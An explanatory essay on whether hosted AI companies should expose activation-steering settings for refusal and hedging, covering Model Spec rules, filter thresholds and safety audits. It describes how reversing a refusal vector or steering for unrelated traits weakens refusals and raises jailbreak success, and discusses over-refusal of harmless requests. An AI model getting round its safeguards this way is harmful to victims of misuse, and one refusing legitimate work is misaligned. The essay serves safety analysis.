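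Only the host can reach a hosted model's activations. Goedecke notes in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that neither ChatGPT nor Claude Code has a steering panel. He suggests that large AI companies have little use for steering in their products because they can train a model to behave as they want.

### Grading caution without steering

Instructions are the usual way to adjust a hosted model, and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour, sets out which instructions its models should follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or physical harm, break laws or undermine the order of authority. Some defaults, such as tone, can change in response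 to context alone, while others, such as truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to roast them generally overrides the default against abuse, but a user who asks for help making a bomb cannot override the hard rule against it.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. However, users can now override one former hard rule, the guidance on controlling the side effects of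 a model's actions.

The Spec therefore distinguishes kinds of caution more than degrees of it. A developer can switch off a default or describe in words how careful the model should be, but the model has to interpret the description and may do so loosely, as GPT-4o did when Kumaran and colleagues gave it a confidence threshold for abstaining.

A content filter is a separate classifier that scores a request or an answer for harm and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer can adjust. A developer can create a similar setting inside the model by training it to begin every refusal with a special token. The software then allows a refusal only if that token's probability exceeds a threshold. For example, the probability might be 0.05 for a recipe, 0.3 for a question about lethal doses and 0.9 for a request to help poison someone. With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses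 only the last request, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes it also refuse the question about doses.

Lowering the score threshold above which a system refuses can add refusals but never remove one, because the scores stay the same. Steering does not guarantee this monotonic behavior, because it changes the computation that produces the answer. However, a threshold does not change the wording of the answers it lets through.

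| Setting | What it changes | Can more caution remove a refusal? | Can it make an answer more careful without refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text the model reads | Yes | Yes |
| Filter threshold | What the software blocks | No | No |
| Refusal-token threshold | Which requests the model declines | No | No |
| Steering strength | The model's activations | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's safe-completion training also makes answers more careful without refusing, but it provides no setting to adjust after training. If a company only wants to change how often its model refuses, a threshold is simpler and more predictable than steering. Steering is more useful for adjusting the answers themselves, though researchers have measured its effects there least.

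### Arguments for exposing the settings

Goodfire made a commercial case for exposing steering settings in November 2024. It argued that prompts often offer only two options, such as concise or not, while features can be set to many strengths. It showed how average response length changed as it steered for conciseness. A company with ten customer segments could keep one prompt and adjust a few features for each segment, instead of maintaining ten prompts. Users could also set their own preferences with sliders.

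Conciseness is an easy example, because length has a natural scale and an answer that is slightly too long does little harm. Goedecke also disputes the contrast with prompting, arguing that wording already gives extremely fine control and that there is little point in steering a model to be more verbose when a developer can just ask. In a later addition to his post, he reports a reply from the programmer known as antirez, who built steering into a program for running DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. Antirez pointed out that steering can change trained behaviour that prompts cannot, most notably refusal. That ability would be equally useful to a toxicology laboratory whose assistant keeps refusing despite its instructions and to a poisoner.

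OpenAI argues for adjustable defaults on grounds of autonomy. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It therefore says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for its broad range of users. OpenAI makes this argument about instructions, but it applies equally to a caution setting for services with different needs. However, the argument covers only defaults, not hard rules. A refusal vector does not separate the two, so turning it down to make a model less preachy may also weaken refusals that OpenAI wants nobody to remove.

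Too much caution makes a model less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model opens with ethical questions for the user to consider. Outright refusals can be even less helpful, and if harmful requests are rare, most refusals are of harmless ones.

Exposing the settings could also make a company's choices easier to check. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A published curve would help in the same way for a caution setting. If a company stated that a preset refuses 2% of ordinary harmless requests, an outside tester could send 1,000 such requests and expect about 20 refusals. A count of 40 would be strong evidence that the figure was wrong for those requests.

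Some researchers want to find problems before anyone steers the model. *Look Before You Steer* proposes flagging features that respond to weak steering and have many close neighbours, since steering one may activate others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict from the original model whether steering one behaviour will strengthen or weaken another. Such forecasts could help developers decide what to test first. But outsiders can audit a prompt or a filter threshold just as well if the company publishes its results, so the auditing argument supports measured settings of any kind.

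### Two safety audits

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers steer a model for a harmless purpose and users cannot change the steering. They used three older chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One steering vector, built from harmless instructions, made the models more compliant. Another made them more likely to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The team then sent each model 400 harmful requests, both as written and after an automated attack program had reworded them.

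The vectors had the effects the developers wanted. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in Llama 2's answers from 61% to 74%. The table shows the effect on safety, measured as the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain requests, compliance vector | 2 | 38.5 |
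| Llama 2 7B, plain requests, JSON vector | 0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, under attack, compliance vector | 77 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B, under attack, JSON vector | 77 | 89 |

The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. The tradeoff was particularly poor on Llama 3. The unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests, so there were few mistaken refusals to prevent, but steering raised the rate of harmful answers by 36.5 points. The JSON result is more worrying for developers, because few would think to run safety tests after changing the output format.

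Xiong and colleagues also tried building the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, and early results showed a smaller loss of safety. Goyal and Daumé had little success with a similar remedy, so a company would have to test this approach on its own model.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, to steer for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusal. They sent the models harmful requests from a standard benchmark, alone and with two simple jailbreak templates.

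Steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points when requests had no template. With a template, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Vectors that pointed away from the model's refusal direction tended to make it less safe, and this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models under one template. Yet removing the overlap reduced the vectors' average effect by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. Developers can therefore use the overlap to identify vectors that may be unsafe, but removing it does not make a vector safe.

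Both audits used fairly small open models without the monitoring and other protections of a commercial product, so steering might reduce safety less in a hosted service. But larger size alone may not help. The larger Qwen models in Li and colleagues' tests started out safer but changed more under steering.

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. Developers should attack the steered model before release, compare it with the unsteered one, and repeat the tests whenever they change the vector, layer or strength.

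### Further arguments against exposure

Steering can bypass the order of authority that OpenAI's Spec depends on. A model can compare a written instruction to ignore safety with a hard rule, but a steering vector alters the activations the model uses to make that comparison. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of steering in models that process images and text, warns that steering can be harder to constrain than prompting because it acts directly on activations and not through the training objective. It also warns that steering can increase hallucination whatever its purpose, so developers should test factual accuracy as well as the behaviour they wanted to change.

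*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that steering carries risks similar to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated areas. It also argues that tests on one task at a time are too limited to reveal these risks. The paper disputes some people's view that steering is safer than retraining because it is easier to interpret and undo. A vector is easy to switch off, but this helps only after somebody has noticed the problem.

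A steering setting is also easy to reverse. *Genesis Steering* notes that the vectors that make models refuse harmless requests also make them comply with harmful ones when applied in the opposite direction. A company that let developers increase a model's caution would have to block negative values on its own servers, or developers could use the same setting to reduce caution.

More settings also give attackers more choice. Suppose a known attack succeeds 5%, 12% and 30% of the time on a service's three presets. If anyone can pick any preset, an attacker will use the third, so the attack will succeed 30% of the time. The average over the presets, about 16%, would understate the risk by about half. A permissive setting can also harm people who didn't choose it. A developer who chooses one gets a more helpful assistant, but the victims of misuse may never have used the service.

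### Five designs for a refusal setting

A company that hosts a model could make steering unavailable, use it only for its own calibration, or expose it in one of three limited ways. These options differ in who is harmed when the setting is wrong.

| Design | Who bears the errors | What to test before release |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | People whose legitimate requests the model refuses by default | The ordinary model, including how well it follows instructions about caution |
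| Internal calibration only | All users, who share a setting they cannot change | The steered model against the unsteered one, on ordinary traffic, borderline requests and attacks |
| Named presets with measured curves | Users of apps whose developers choose badly, and victims of misuse at the most permissive preset | Every preset separately, and whether the presets differ reliably |
| A range that only adds caution | Users who lose useful answers | Every permitted step for falling refusal rates, incoherent text and refusals of urgent questions |
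| Wider ranges for verified users | Victims of misuse if verification fails or someone steals an account | The most permissive setting on the permitted topics, under attack, and the verification itself |

A company can reasonably keep steering settings closed if instructions work well enough. O'Brien and colleagues got mixed results when they compared a safety instruction with steering, so each company has to repeat the comparison on its own product. Closed settings are worst for the toxicologist, because if training has made the refusal too strong for instructions to change, the laboratory has to wait for a new model or switch to another provider.

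Internal calibration leaves the decision to the company, which has most of the relevant information. The company can see how common harmful requests are in its traffic, which largely determines whether a further step of caution is worthwhile. It can also use steering to find a suitable level and then train the model to behave that way, so that the final product contains no steering vector. However, a single mistake affects every user, and users may not notice it. In its *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, OpenAI promised to be transparent when it significantly adapts model behaviour in its own products. A change in a steering setting would deserve the same transparency.

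Presets are easier to test than a slider because there are only a few of them. Hewitt recommends expecting that a model may process any intervention in a complex way, and evaluating thoroughly rather than assuming that directions behave linearly. His vector steered for a different task at each strength, so good results at a low and a high setting do not guarantee good results at a setting between them. The company would therefore test each preset and block all other strengths.

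A preset's name should describe behaviour, such as the highest over-refusal rate developers should expect on a published test set. OpenAI calls its Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and presets could work the same way. The company could start with steering, switch to a filter threshold or a newly trained model if that worked better, and keep the name as long as the measured behaviour stayed the same. For refusal rates, a filter threshold may well be better from the start.

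A range that only adds caution is the least useful to an attacker. It would suit the homework service but would not help the toxicologist. It would still need testing, because steering more strongly towards refusal does not always make a model refuse more harmful requests, as Joad and colleagues found with Llama. A company would have to end the range before those refusals start to fall.

Extra refusals can also be dangerous. A parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed bleach needs an answer, but a model steered towards refusal may decline because the question mentions poison. OpenAI's 2025 Spec promised people easy access to safety-critical information in the company's own products. Test sets for a cautious preset should include such emergencies, since refusing even one may matter more than refusing many requests for jokes.

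Wider ranges for verified users would serve the toxicologist best. Verification can help a great deal if it lowers the share of harmful requests. Suppose a more permissive setting lowers the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests by the same number of percentage points. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model answers 999 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. If verification reduces that share to one in 100,000, the number rises to 99,999. However, the remaining harmful requests could be more serious, because a chemist with bad intentions can do more with a partial answer than most people can.

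The company would also need to restrict the topic, because confirming someone's identity does not limit what they ask. Lee and colleagues' conditional method could in principle do this, but its detector makes mistakes, and anyone who stole a laboratory's password would get the same access as its staff. Under the terms of its 2024 programme, Anthropic selected applicants, monitored their use and could revoke their access. A permissive setting would need at least these controls. Hard rules would have to hold at every steering strength. A refusal vector can weaken them, so a separate safeguard, such as a filter that the customer cannot adjust, should enforce them.

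The present evidence best supports internal calibration. A company could then offer a few presets that add caution, once it has measured their effects on its own model. The case for permissive presets is weaker, because steering away from refusal reduced resistance to jailbreaks in all four models that Goyal and Daumé tested and in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

### Settings for hedging

*Introducing the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in 2024, makes the ban on providing hazardous information a rule and "Express uncertainty" a default, and OpenAI has treated the two differently ever since. This distinction fits the difference in who is affected by errors. Someone who chooses blunt answers for their own trivia questions is the main person misled. But if a developer makes that choice for a medical or financial app, the errors affect users who may not know the setting exists.

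Developers can have an interest in hiding doubt, since a confident assistant may sell more. On truthfulness, OpenAI wants departures from the default to follow an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible and does not happen through gradual drift. An app that turned hedging down would meet this standard only if its users could see the setting.

Of the five designs, internal calibration suits hedging best, because the company can compare stated confidence with how often the model is right. Closing every setting to users would be harder to justify for hedging than for refusal, because users can reasonably differ over whether they want a percentage, a phrase such as "probably" or a short note at the end, and all three can express the same degree of doubt. A company could offer this choice without steering, but it would need to test whether readers understand each format and whether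 changing the format affects accuracy.

Presets could also set how sure the model must be before it answers. Each preset would need published figures for the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that are right. Both are needed because a preset called "careful" could withhold many correct answers while making the remaining ones only slightly more reliable, as steering towards low confidence did in Kumaran and colleagues' tests.

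It makes little sense to let users only increase hedging. Added doubt makes a well-calibrated model worse, and a doubtful tone can lead someone to ignore correct instructions in an emergency. Most uses also don't require verifying users before letting them reduce hedging, because confident wording gives them no new ability to cause harm.

A hedging vector needs the same safety tests as a refusal vector because it may also affect refusals, as Itai and colleagues' vector for missing knowledge did. Before a company lets users turn hedging down, it should check that, at the lowest setting, the model still refuses harmful requests and still indicates when it lacks the information to answer.
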